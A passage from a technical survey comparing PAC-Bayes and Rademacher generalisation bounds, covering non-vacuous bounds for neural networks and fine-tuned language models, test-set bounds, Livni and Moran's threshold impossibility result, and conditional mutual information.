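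Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) report in *Bound to Disagree* how far such posteriors move from their priors. They first trained a network on 20% of the training data for MNIST, or 60–70% for CIFAR-10, and then trained a Gaussian posterior with the software of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The divergence was 4.7 nats on MNIST and 1.6 nats on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the learning had happened while training the prior. The bounds were 2.28% on MNIST and 14.04% on CIFAR-10, and the Gibbs classifiers' test errors were 0.82% and 11.33%.

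On MNIST, even that bound is probably larger than necessary. With about 35,000 examples left to compute the bound and a training error close to the test error, the small-kl formula gives about 1.1%. The excess seems to come from estimating the posterior's average error with a limited number of random draws.

### Language models

Compression works well for fine-tuned language models. If the pretrained weights do not depend on the fine-tuning data, the prior can be centred on them, and the code needs to describe only the update.

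Lotfi and colleagues (2024) gave non-vacuous bounds for pretraining itself. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, so they made it bounded by mixing the model's predictions with a small uniform probability. Their guarantee covers the compressed model with these smoothed predictions.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of models that reinforcement learning has trained on tasks with checkable answers. Such a model samples its output at random, which creates a second source of error besides the choice of prompts. The proof handles this with the Gumbel-max trick. Adding suitable random noise to each token's score and taking the highest gives the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The noise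 does not depend on the model, so the output becomes a fixed function of prompt, noise and weights. With m training prompts, n sampled answers to each and an update of C bits, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n)·√( ( C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ) ) / (2m) )

Training affects the bound only through C and the training accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues trained a large update first and then compressed what it had learned into a smaller one. They trained a "teacher", based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning with LoRA, which adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher's token choices on the student's own outputs. Each of the student's corrections had only 16 trainable numbers, rounded to five levels.

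The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The lower bounds on its accuracy were within 6–11% of the measured value and exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9–51%. The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 438,908 to 2,544,390 training prompts. Estimating the training accuracy from only 4,096 of the prompts saved computing time but added another small penalty.

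Except on database queries, the penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7–8%, which by the formula corresponds to an update of less than about one kilobyte. Counting all 4 billion weights at 16 bits each would make the penalty more than 200 (20,000%), and even the standard LoRA update was too large to give a non-vacuous bound. Training the small update by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average.

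The bound assumes that the base model is independent of the fine-tuning prompts, which is hard to check because many public problem sets may have been in its pretraining data.

Other work certifies smaller changes to a language model's behaviour. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade the outputs of other models, and its tightest results come from a generalised form of Catoni's bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the choice of a prompt for a model with fixed weights, so the prior is a distribution over texts. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and there are 500 labelled examples. A uniform prior gives a divergence of 1,151 nats and a vacuous gap bound of 1.08. A prior that assigns more probability to plausible text, and gives each token in the prompt a probability of one in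 ten on average, reduces the divergence to 230 nats and the gap bound to 0.49.

### Could a Rademacher analysis use the same ingredients?

Dziugaite and Roy used a randomised predictor, a posterior trained to minimise the bound, and a prior centred at initialisation. Later work added compression and data-dependent priors. Each of these has a counterpart in Rademacher theory, though often with worse constants.

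A Rademacher analysis can cover randomised predictors by using the class of all posteriors within a fixed divergence of the prior. The table shows this analysis for the Gibbs classifier with 600 hidden units.

| Analysis | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, small-kl form | 0.161 |
| PAC-Bayes, square-root form | 0.245 |
| Rademacher, posteriors with divergence up to 5,144 | 0.47 |
| Theorem of Kakade and colleagues (2008) | 1.41 |
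| Rademacher, all settings of the weights | about 1 |

The third row assumes that the analyst fixed the limit of 5,144 in advance and subtracted 1/2 from every loss. Its bound is not vacuous, but it is only just better than guessing. Restricting the class to posteriors near the prior more than halves the Rademacher bound. The remaining improvement, from 0.47 to 0.161, comes from better constants and the fast rate.

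A learner can also train to minimise a Rademacher bound. The theorem covers every predictor in the class, so the learner can look for one with both a small norm and a small training error. Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation gave a higher training error (0.028 instead of 0.001) but a smaller complexity term, and penalising the norm makes the same trade-off.

The counterpart of a prior centred at initialisation is a ball around the initial weights. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* is the main attempt so far to get non-vacuous numbers this way. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, it measures the distance from initialisation by a path norm:

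κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁽⁰⁾‖

Here wⱼ is the vector of incoming weights of hidden unit j, wⱼ⁽⁰⁾ is its initial value, and vⱼ is the unit's outgoing weight. A unit adds almost nothing to the path-norm term if its incoming weights barely change or its outgoing weight is close to zero. The bound also has a term for the network's initial random features. Width enters the path-norm term only through a logarithm, whereas several earlier bounds based on distance from initialisation grow with the square root of the width.

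The usual rescaling argument for ReLU units fails when the ball is not centred at zero, so the proof groups the units by how far they have moved, in bands whose radius doubles each time. It bounds the complexity of each band after dividing by the distance moved, then combines the bands, which loosens the bound logarithmically.

The experiments classified the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The networks had up to 2¹⁸ hidden units on MNIST and 2¹⁷ on CIFAR-10. The loss was a ramp between margins of 0 and 1. With all constants included, the bound on the gap stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds in the comparison did.

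This shows that Rademacher bounds for heavily overparameterised networks can be non-vacuous, but it is a weaker result than Dziugaite and Roy's. The values appear only as curves, and a gap bound below 1 need not be below 0.5, the error of guessing. For the widest MNIST network, the gap bound grows by between about 0.07 and 0.27 for each unit of path norm, depending on how correlated the images are. Even at the lower rate, the path norm would have to be below about 7 for the gap bound to fall under 0.5. Training also stopped early, once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of epochs, which helps keep the weights near their initial values. However, the guarantee applies to the trained network itself, with no added noise, compression or held-out data.

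For deeper networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) also bounds the Rademacher complexity of a ball around initialisation. Earlier bounds of this kind usually grew exponentially with depth, but this one has no explicit dependence on depth. The paper's results are rates, so they don't show whether such a bound would be below 1 for a trained deep network.

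Compression bounds hardly need PAC-Bayes. Fewer than 2^(C+1) networks have descriptions of at most C bits, so Massart's lemma bounds their Rademacher complexity, and the resulting main term is only about twice the PAC-Bayes one. Zhu and colleagues reject Rademacher complexity because it grows with the number of parameters, which is true for the class of all 4-billion-parameter models but not for the class of one-kilobyte updates. For that smaller class, the penalty of 7–8% would become roughly 14–16%, and the bound would still beat the base model in the domains with the largest improvements.

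A data-dependent prior corresponds to a class chosen on held-out data. The analyst trains on one part of the sample, takes a small ball around the result, and computes the ball's Rademacher complexity on the other part. Consider the MNIST posterior of Bazinet and colleagues, assuming about 35,000 examples for the bound and a training error equal to the test error. The Rademacher complexity of all posteriors within 4.7 nats of the learned prior gives a bound of about 3.3%, while the small-kl bound is 1.1%. Both theories can therefore use this method, and the choice between them matters less as the neighbourhood shrinks.

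Some researchers tie the class to the training algorithm instead. Sarah Sachs and colleagues (2023) bound the Rademacher complexity of sets of predictors that depend on the algorithm and the data. *Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single training steps. It measures how well random signs can correlate with the gradient errors along the updates an optimiser could make. This gives a lower bound on how much one step reduces the true loss. The result sometimes shows which of two optimisers makes more progress, but it does not bound the error of the finished network.

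### What if the bound covers a different network?

The usual objection to non-vacuous bounds is that they apply to a different network from the one people planned to use. Dziugaite and Roy's original network with 600 hidden units had a test error of 1.8%, while its noisy version had 3.4%. Their bound of 16.1% applies only to the noisy version.

Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain generalisation, and the original network and its randomised version may be similar enough for that. None of 10,000 draws from the posterior was closer to its centre than the original network. The original network therefore lies well inside a large region of good solutions, which is the structure they wanted to identify. With random labels, by contrast, the optimisation moved the centre a long way from the original weights. Even with true labels, the original network could still be an unusually bad point in a good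 region, so these results do not guarantee that it generalises well. They suggest that margins might provide the missing guarantee.

Someone who is willing to use a modified network can at least avoid drawing a new one for every prediction. A disintegrated bound applies to a single network h drawn once from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

kl( L̂(h), L(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

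The proof changes one step of Maurer's. It multiplies exp(m·kl(L̂(h), L(h))) by P(h)/Q(h), which turns an average over Q into one over P. The product therefore averages at most 2√m when h is drawn from the posterior Q, and Markov's inequality applies as before.

The only new difficulty is that the log ratio varies from draw to draw. For Gaussians with independent weights, its variance is at most twice the divergence if no weight has more variance under the posterior than under the prior. In the 600-unit example, that condition would limit the standard deviation to about 100 nats, compared with a mean of 5,144. If the drawn network has the average training error, a log ratio two standard deviations above the mean would raise the bound only from 0.161 to about 0.165. A single random draw is therefore almost as easy to certify as the Gibbs classifier. The guarantee still doesn't cover the original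 network, and covering the best of many draws requires a further union bound.

Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's error using a surrogate, a simpler predictor with a good bound of its own. If the original network is wrong on an input, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. The original network's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, which can be estimated from unlabelled examples.

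Derandomising adds the disagreement term to the bound, and this term can be large. With a PAC-Bayes surrogate, the MNIST bound rises from 2.28% for the Gibbs classifier to 4.83% for the original network, although the original has the lower test error (0.50%). For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, the bound rises from 14.04% to 28.13%. A compressed surrogate gives bounds of 3.45% on MNIST and 35.06% on CIFAR-10. A recent norm-based bound on the same unmodified networks gives about 3 × 10⁸ percent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10.

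They also applied the method to language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Their Huber loss is at most 0.18 in this setting. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010.

Göring and colleagues get a bound without noise or compression. They divide the training data into five folds and, for each fold, train a fold network on the other four. They classify the held-out images by the labels of their nearest neighbours in the fold network's last hidden layer. They then add up the error of this nearest-neighbour classifier, its disagreement with the fold network, and the fold network's disagreement with the network trained on all the data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the bound is 12.4% after allowing for sampling error.

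They also suggest why noise in the weights lowers accuracy so much. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a ResNet-18, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier still reached 84%. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the final linear layer.

The table lists the strongest 2026 results described here. Errors are under the 0-or-1 loss, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

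| Source | Predictor covered | Data | Bound | Measured on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | Gibbs classifier with a learned prior | MNIST | 2.28% | 0.82% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Gibbs classifier with a learned prior | CIFAR-10 | 14.04% | 11.33% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | unmodified network, surrogate tested on held-out data | MNIST | 1.79% | 0.50% |
| Göring and colleagues | unmodified ResNet-50, held-out folds | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 4.3% |
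| Göring and colleagues | unmodified ResNet-50, held-out folds | CIFAR-100 | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | compressed update to Qwen3.5-4B | four task types | 6–11% below the student's accuracy | not applicable |

### Is a test set better?

The three rows for unmodified networks rely on held-out data, not on PAC-Bayes. This raises the more serious objection that an ordinary test set usually gives a small, valid bound with less effort than PAC-Bayes.

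Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge this. With 10,000 test images, the upper bound on their original network's error is about 2.3%, which is 0.5 percentage points above the measured 1.8%. A test on 30 images with at most one mistake would match their PAC-Bayes bound, giving an upper bound of 16.1% at the same confidence level.

The same comparison applies to the language-model bounds. If Zhu and colleagues had held out 4,096 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that the measured accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. This guarantee could also have covered the teacher, with no loss of accuracy from compression. They also note that the compression penalty disappears for data from a new distribution if the model does not depend on those data.

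A learned prior makes the PAC-Bayes bound resemble a test-set bound. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero, leaving only the error on examples not used to train the prior, plus a confidence term. For one fixed classifier, the exact binomial test-set bound is tighter because it has no ln(2√m) term. Of the surrogates that Bazinet and colleagues tried, the best on both datasets was a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. With it, they certified that the original network's error was at most 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10.

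Even these figures are larger than necessary if the held-out examples have labels. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. Testing the original network on that many labelled images would give a bound of about 6.5%. The surrogate is useful when the spare examples are unlabelled. Göring and colleagues could also have tested each fold network on its held-out fold. The nearest-neighbour step helps diagnose where errors come from, but it loosens the bound.

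The best case for PAC-Bayes is a small sample, where holding out data leaves too little for training. Andrew Foong and colleagues (2021) examined this case in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using simple one-dimensional tasks with around 30 examples, for which they could optimise both the prior and the form of the bound. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with test-set bounds based on Chernoff's inequality, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees.

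PAC-Bayes has two other advantages. Its guarantee holds for every posterior at once, so a learner can use the bound to choose between models without needing a new test set for each choice. It also links the guarantee to a property of the trained network. A test set would show that the network trained on true labels generalises and the one trained on random labels does not. The divergences add a possible reason: fitting the true labels required much less information about the weights (5,144 nats, compared with 201,131 for the random labels).

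## When does only Rademacher complexity give a guarantee?

Rademacher complexity can give a guarantee that PAC-Bayes cannot if a class can label any sample in only a few ways, but no prior puts enough weight on the predictor that training will choose. The standard example is learning a cut-off point on a line. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that for every algorithm for this task, there is a data distribution on which PAC-Bayes gives no useful guarantee. However, the theorem applies only when inputs are specified to enormous precision, and it does not cover priors chosen using part of the data.

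### Thresholds on a line

A threshold predictor labels a number −1 if it is at most k and +1 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and some threshold labels all of them correctly, which makes the distribution "realisable". A learner that picks any threshold consistent with its m training examples can err only on inputs between that threshold and the true one, where no training example lies. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error is therefore at most ln(2/δ)/m. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0037.

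The Rademacher bound is looser, but it does not depend on how many thresholds exist. On m distinct points, thresholds produce only m + 1 labellings, one for each position of the cut-off among the sorted points. Massart's lemma with N = m + 1 gives R ≤ √(2 ln(m+1)/m), or 0.118, and the standard theorem then bounds the gap by 0.27. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss lowers the bound to 0.16.

Calculating the complexity exactly lowers the bound on the gap further, to 0.09. If we sort the points and add up their random signs from left to right, the threshold that best matches the signs has its cut-off where the running total peaks. The complexity is therefore the average peak height divided by m, which for a random walk is about 0.8/√m, or 0.025. Like any bound for a whole class, this one also covers every Gibbs classifier over thresholds.

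Livni and Moran's theorem concerns the divergence. Fix a sample size m and any number B, however large. For every learning algorithm there is a realisable distribution such that, whatever the prior, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample

KL(Q||P) > B or L(Q) > 1/4

The algorithm can use predictors that are not thresholds and add any kind of noise. The prior can depend on the data distribution, because the PAC-Bayes proof only requires independence from the sample. Fast-rate forms of the theorem don't help, since they contain the same divergence.

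### A learner and a distribution that defeats it

A learner can spread its posterior evenly over all thresholds consistent with the sample. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* works through bounds for thresholds between 0 and 1 in a similar way, with a uniform prior and with thresholds grouped by their responses on the training inputs. This approach works well when the inputs are spread evenly over a known range. About 2/m of all thresholds are then consistent with a sample of m examples, so for 1,000 examples the divergence from a uniform prior is only about 6.5 nats, however finely the range is divided. This gives a square-root bound of 0.08 on the gap.

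Now suppose the inputs are powers of 1,000, from 1,000 up to 1,000ⁿ, all equally likely, and the lower half have the label −1. If x is the smallest training input labelled +1, at least 99.9% of the consistent thresholds lie between x/1,000 and x, so the posterior concentrates there. From one sample to the next, x varies over roughly n/m possible values, and no prior can give high probability to all of them. Even the best prior therefore gives a divergence of about ln(n/m), which grows without limit as n increases.

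Another learner could handle these inputs by spreading its posterior evenly over the logarithm of the threshold, but it would fail in the same way on inputs whose logarithms are powers of 1,000.

### The general proof

Livni and Moran find a bad distribution for an arbitrary algorithm using Ramsey theory, which studies the regular patterns that every sufficiently large structure must contain. They take any m + 1 points from the domain, leave one out, and run the algorithm on the others with some order and labelling. They then record the probability, rounded to a fine grid, that the resulting Gibbs classifier labels the missing point +1. They repeat this for every choice of missing point, order and labelling, and treat the list of results as the "colour" of that set of points.

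The number of possible colours depends on m and the grid, but not on the size of the domain. So, by Ramsey's theorem, a large enough domain contains a large subset in which all sets of m + 1 points have the same colour. On this subset, the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the training points rather than their values.

The bad distribution is uniform over this subset, with label −1 on the lower half and +1 on the upper half. For a given order and labelling, the probability that the Gibbs classifier outputs +1 at a new point depends only on how many training points lie below that point. A classifier with an error well below 1/2 must usually output −1 at low points and +1 at high ones, so its probability of outputting +1 must change somewhere, and it can change in only m places. To get the error below about 1/4, at least one of these jumps must be at least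 1/(8m).

Each jump is at a training point. If that point moves without changing the order of the sample, the jump moves with it, so the posterior contains information about the point's exact position. If there are K possible positions, we can find the jump by drawing enough predictors from the posterior, averaging their outputs, and using binary search. The number of draws needed is proportional to ln ln K divided by the square of the jump's size.

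Draws from a fixed prior can't find most of these positions. The search returns only one position each time, so the probability of returning a typical position is of order 1/K. The posterior's draws return the right one at least half the time. This difference requires a total divergence of order ln K, and dividing by the number of draws gives

KL(Q||P) ≥ c · (size of the jump)² · ln K / ln ln K

for some constant c > 0. With a larger domain, K can be as large as we like, while the size of the jump depends only on m.

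### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem fixes the algorithm first, then the distribution, then the prior. The result is false if the distribution is fixed before the algorithm. Suppose the inputs are uniform over a large set that the learner knows. The learner can restrict itself to 100 thresholds at evenly spaced percentiles, one of which agrees with the true threshold on at least 99.5% of inputs. With a uniform prior over the 100 thresholds, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the selected threshold has a training error of 0.005 on 1,000 examples, the small-kl form bounds its true error by 0.025.

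This is why Livni and Moran could not use the standard method for impossibility proofs, which is to find one distribution that is hard for every algorithm. The classical lower bound based on the VC dimension works this way, and it applies even to algorithms that are given the distribution. For thresholds, they had to choose a hard distribution separately for each algorithm.

The learner doesn't need to know the distribution if it can use part of the sample to choose its list. With 1,000 examples, it can place thresholds at the first 500 inputs, add one below them all, and put a uniform prior on these 501 predictors. The divergence is then at most 6.2 nats. If the best predictor makes one error on the other 500 examples, the small-kl bound on its true error is 0.033, regardless of the size of the domain. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which only covers priors that are independent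 of the whole sample.

### How much does this matter in practice?

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so with 64-bit inputs at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds behave differently. The divergence from a uniform prior is therefore at most 64 ln 2, or 44.4 nats. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root form bounds the gap by 0.16. The table compares this with the three Rademacher calculations and shows how many bits of precision make the PAC-Bayes bound the larger one.

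| Rademacher calculation | Bound on the gap | PAC-Bayes is larger beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Massart's lemma, losses of 0 and 1 | 0.27 | about 200 bits |
| Massart's lemma, after subtracting 1/2 | 0.16 | about 60 bits |
| Exact complexity | 0.09 | about 12 bits |

At ordinary precision, the comparison therefore depends mostly on how carefully the analyst estimates the Rademacher complexity. Using the small-kl form changes the comparison again. For a threshold with no training errors, this form bounds the true error by 0.05 at 64 bits of precision and by less than 0.09 up to about 120 bits, and the bound reaches 0.5 only at nearly 1,000 bits.

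The proved lower bound is much weaker than these figures suggest. Livni and Moran show that a useful PAC-Bayes bound for n thresholds requires a sample size of at least order log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to bring it to 1 or below. With base-2 logarithms, log* n is 5 for n = 2⁶⁴ and still 5 for a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The explicit formula in their theorem gives no restriction for 64-bit inputs and samples of two or more examples.

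They call this mild dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result, and leave open whether a sample of order log* n would be enough. They suggest borrowing ideas from differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the output. One algorithm from that field learns thresholds from (log* n)² examples, up to smaller factors.

The theorem matters more for explaining generalisation. In one dimension, the nearest-neighbour rule is a consistent threshold learner, so its error falls at the 1/m rate on every realisable distribution. A bias towards some prior, in the sense that PAC-Bayes measures, cannot explain its success on all of these distributions, even if the prior can depend on the distribution.

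### Which classes have this problem?

For worst-case distributions, the Littlestone dimension determines when only Rademacher complexity gives a guarantee. Suppose examples arrive one at a time, and a learner has to predict each label before seeing it. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner while keeping the labels consistent with some predictor in the class. For n thresholds it is about log₂ n, because the adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of the remaining range and declaring the learner wrong. For thresholds on an infinite domain it is infinite, although their VC dimension is 1.

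Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, collect results that together show that a class has a learner whose divergence grows more slowly than m, with a prior that can depend on the distribution, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. For classes with finite Littlestone dimension, *Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity* (2022) gives the stronger result that some learner reveals only a bounded amount of information about its sample, whatever the sample size.

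The same condition decides whether a class can be learned with approximate differential privacy. *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) compares the two requirements. Privacy requires the output distribution to change little when any one example changes, while PAC-Bayes requires it to be close to a fixed distribution only for typical samples. Livni and Moran's proof adapts an earlier impossibility proof for private learning. Their proof is harder because one bad sample is enough to violate privacy but not the PAC-Bayes requirement.

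The condition is stricter if a single prior has to work for every distribution. Moran and colleagues prove that this stricter condition is equivalent to learnability under pure differential privacy, the stronger version. Classes that satisfy it have a learner with no training errors and a divergence of order ln m. These classes include linear classifiers with a margin, which fits the close agreement between the two theories for those classifiers.

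If a class has finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension, uniform convergence holds for every distribution, but no learner keeps the divergence between its posterior and the prior small for every distribution. Rademacher complexity therefore has a worst-case advantage over PAC-Bayesian bounds for these classes.

### Priors that depend on a ghost sample

The Rademacher proof avoids the problem by using an imaginary second sample, often called a ghost sample. PAC-Bayes can do the same. In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) let the prior depend on all 2m examples, arranged in m pairs, but not on which member of each pair belongs to the training sample. Given the pairs, that choice is still a fair coin flip for each pair, so the proof has the randomness it needs.

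For thresholds, the learner can always choose the smallest threshold with the fewest training errors, which is either next to a training point or below all of them. Given the 2m points, the prior therefore needs to cover only about 2m thresholds, and the divergence is at most about ln(2m), or 7.6 nats for 1,000 training examples. This limit is the same for every possible ghost sample, so the ghost sample doesn't have to exist.

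The argument extends to any class of VC dimension d. Some learner that minimises the training error has a divergence of at most d ln(2m). If a learner's output can be reconstructed from k of its training examples, its divergence is at most k ln(2m).

Averaging over samples leads to conditional mutual information, which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced in 2020. It measures how much the learned predictor reveals about which member of each pair was in the training sample, for someone who already knows all 2m examples. It is also the smallest average divergence that any prior of this kind can achieve. It is never more than m ln 2, because there are only m coin tosses to reveal. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most

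√( 2·CMI / m )

where CMI is the conditional mutual information. For thresholds this is √(2 ln(2m)/m), or 0.123 with 1,000 examples. The corresponding Rademacher term, from Massart's lemma after subtracting 1/2, is √(2 ln(m+1)/m), or 0.118. Once the prior can depend on the ghost sample, the two theories agree almost exactly.

Grünwald and colleagues also obtain faster rates under a Bernstein condition. Let h* be the best predictor in the class, and let D(h) be the difference between the losses of h and h* on a random example. The condition requires constants B ≥ 1 and β between 0 and 1 such that every h in the class satisfies

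E[ D(h)² ] ≤ B · ( E[ D(h) ] )^β

A predictor nearly as good as the best must then have nearly the same losses. If K is the average divergence from the ghost-sample prior and the learner minimises its training error, the average gap is at most of order (K/m)^(1/(2−β)). This is the usual square-root rate when β = 0, which bounded losses always satisfy, and K/m when β = 1.

Thresholds satisfy the condition with β = 1 when each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability below 1/2. The training error then doesn't approach zero, so a standard PAC-Bayes bound shrinks only like √(KL/m), while the new bound on the average gap is of order (ln m)/m. On a single sample, the gap still fluctuates by about 1/√m, as it would for one fixed predictor, but the divergence no longer multiplies this fluctuation.

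The fast bound has large constants. For noiseless thresholds and 1,000 examples, the fast bound on the average gap is 0.22, which is worse than the slow bound of 0.123. In the version that holds with probability 0.95, the confidence term alone is about 16, and it falls below 1 only with more than 250,000 examples. In classification, the best value of β is also usually unknown, so the learner can't compute the fast bound from data alone.

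### Gradient descent on convex losses

Another limitation of PAC-Bayes appears in stochastic convex optimisation, where the learner chooses a weight vector from a ball to minimise an average loss that is convex in the weights and has limited slope. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent has an average gap of order 1/√m in any number of dimensions. The proof uses stability, meaning that replacing one training example changes the output only slightly.

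Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, constructed a problem where PAC-Bayes can't reproduce this rate in the usual way. Each example z is a string of d random bits, and the loss of a weight vector w in the unit ball is

f(w, z) = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ + max(0, w₁, …, w_d)

where λ is a very small constant. The dimension d is about 1.5·m²·2ᵐ, so by chance about 1.5·m² coordinates are zero in every training example. Gradient descent moves each of these "bad" coordinates by one full step and hardly moves the others. Anyone who sees the final weights can therefore list the bad coordinates. A new example almost never has zeros in all of them, so the list reveals which examples were in the training sample, and the conditional mutual information is of order m.

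Adding Gaussian noise to the weights doesn't solve this, because noise small enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged is too small to hide the bad coordinates. With constant probability, the standard and conditional PAC-Bayes bounds both stay above a positive constant however large the sample is, while the true gap is of order 1/√m.

Rademacher complexity does no better here, because uniform convergence over the unit ball fails too. Take the weight vector with −1 at one bad coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Its loss is 1 − λ on examples with a 1 at that coordinate and 0 on the rest, so its training loss is zero and its true loss is about 1/2. Any bound that covers the whole ball must be at least as large as this gap. Only the stability proof gives the correct rate for all problems of this type.

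In this problem, a Rademacher analysis would also succeed with a smaller class, a small ball around the origin. The final weights have length of order 1/√m, the loss is zero at the origin, and its slope is at most 4, so all weight vectors that close to the origin have a gap of order 1/√m at most. A PAC-Bayes analysis could do equally well by replacing the final weights with the origin, which makes the divergence zero. The example therefore rules out PAC-Bayes arguments that use Gaussian noise around the final weights, but not every PAC-Bayes argument. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether other substitutes for the learned weights could work.

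Rademacher complexity does succeed in a simpler case from the same paper. The loss is −⟨w, z⟩, and each example is one of 2m² perpendicular unit vectors. Gradient descent returns a weighted sum of its training examples, so the nonzero weights again reveal the sample, as do the losses alone. The usual Rademacher bound for linear functions is still of order 1/√m.

Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, extended this kind of failure from gradient descent to every accurate learner. The loss is the squared distance between the weights w and an example z, and Livni showed that the mutual information between the learned weights and the sample must grow with the dimension d. This mutual information is the smallest average divergence between posterior and prior that any fixed prior can achieve, so the result also limits PAC-Bayes. Rademacher complexity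 still gives a bound of order 1/√m, because the squared length of w is the same for every example and cancels from the generalisation gap, leaving a linear function of w.

For learners with the optimal error rate, the information is at least of order d/m^3.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this forces the resulting generalisation bound to be vacuous only when d exceeds m^4.5, which is about 3 × 10¹³ for 1,000 examples.

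These lower bounds apply to the learned weights themselves, and later work avoids the bounds by analysing a compressed version of the weights. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) project the weights onto a random low-dimensional space and add noise there. They bound how much this changes the generalisation gap. The compressed weights can have a much larger loss than the original ones, as long as their generalisation gap is similar.

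For a linear loss with slope at most G and weights of length at most W, projecting to one dimension bounds the average gap by 8GW/√m, for every algorithm, distribution and dimension. The same method covers Livni's example. Sefidgaran and colleagues also report that an earlier compression-based bound gives a rate of 1/m on the counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues. For the linear loss, uniform convergence still bounds the average gap more tightly, by GW/√m, and with less work. The largest gap over these weights is GW times the distance between the sample mean of the examples and their true mean, and that distance averages at most 1/√m when the examples have length at most 1.

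## When do both fail?

Both theories can fail even when a classifier is almost never wrong. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed such a linear classifier for which every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1. A two-sided bound limits how far the training error can be from the true error in either direction. They also showed that the usual derandomised PAC-Bayes bounds can't be small for this classifier. Most replies either use a one-sided bound or apply the bound to a slightly different predictor.

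### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, using a batch size of 1 and stopping once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples, m, increased, the test error fell as m^(−0.43), while the two spectral bounds of 2017, measured from the initial weights, grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6.

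The bounds increased with the training set size m, when they should have decreased, because the weights grew. The product of the spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to m, and the distance from initialisation rose at least as fast as m^0.4. Together, these increases more than cancelled the division by √m.

Several obvious fixes didn't help. With the median margin instead of a margin of 10, the bounds still grew as m^0.48, and half the training examples counted as errors. Measuring distance from a better reference point than the initial weights also looks unpromising, because networks trained from the same initialisation on two independent samples moved further apart as m grew. With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds stayed almost flat while the test error fell as m^(−0.35).

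Larger batches gave better bounds. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as m^(−0.23), while the test error fell faster, as m^(−0.44). With m fixed at 16,384 training examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the noise in small-batch updates moves the weights further from their initial values.

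These measurements concern particular bounds, and a bound based on a better norm might behave differently. The linear example is meant to rule out uniform convergence whatever hypothesis class the analyst chooses.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

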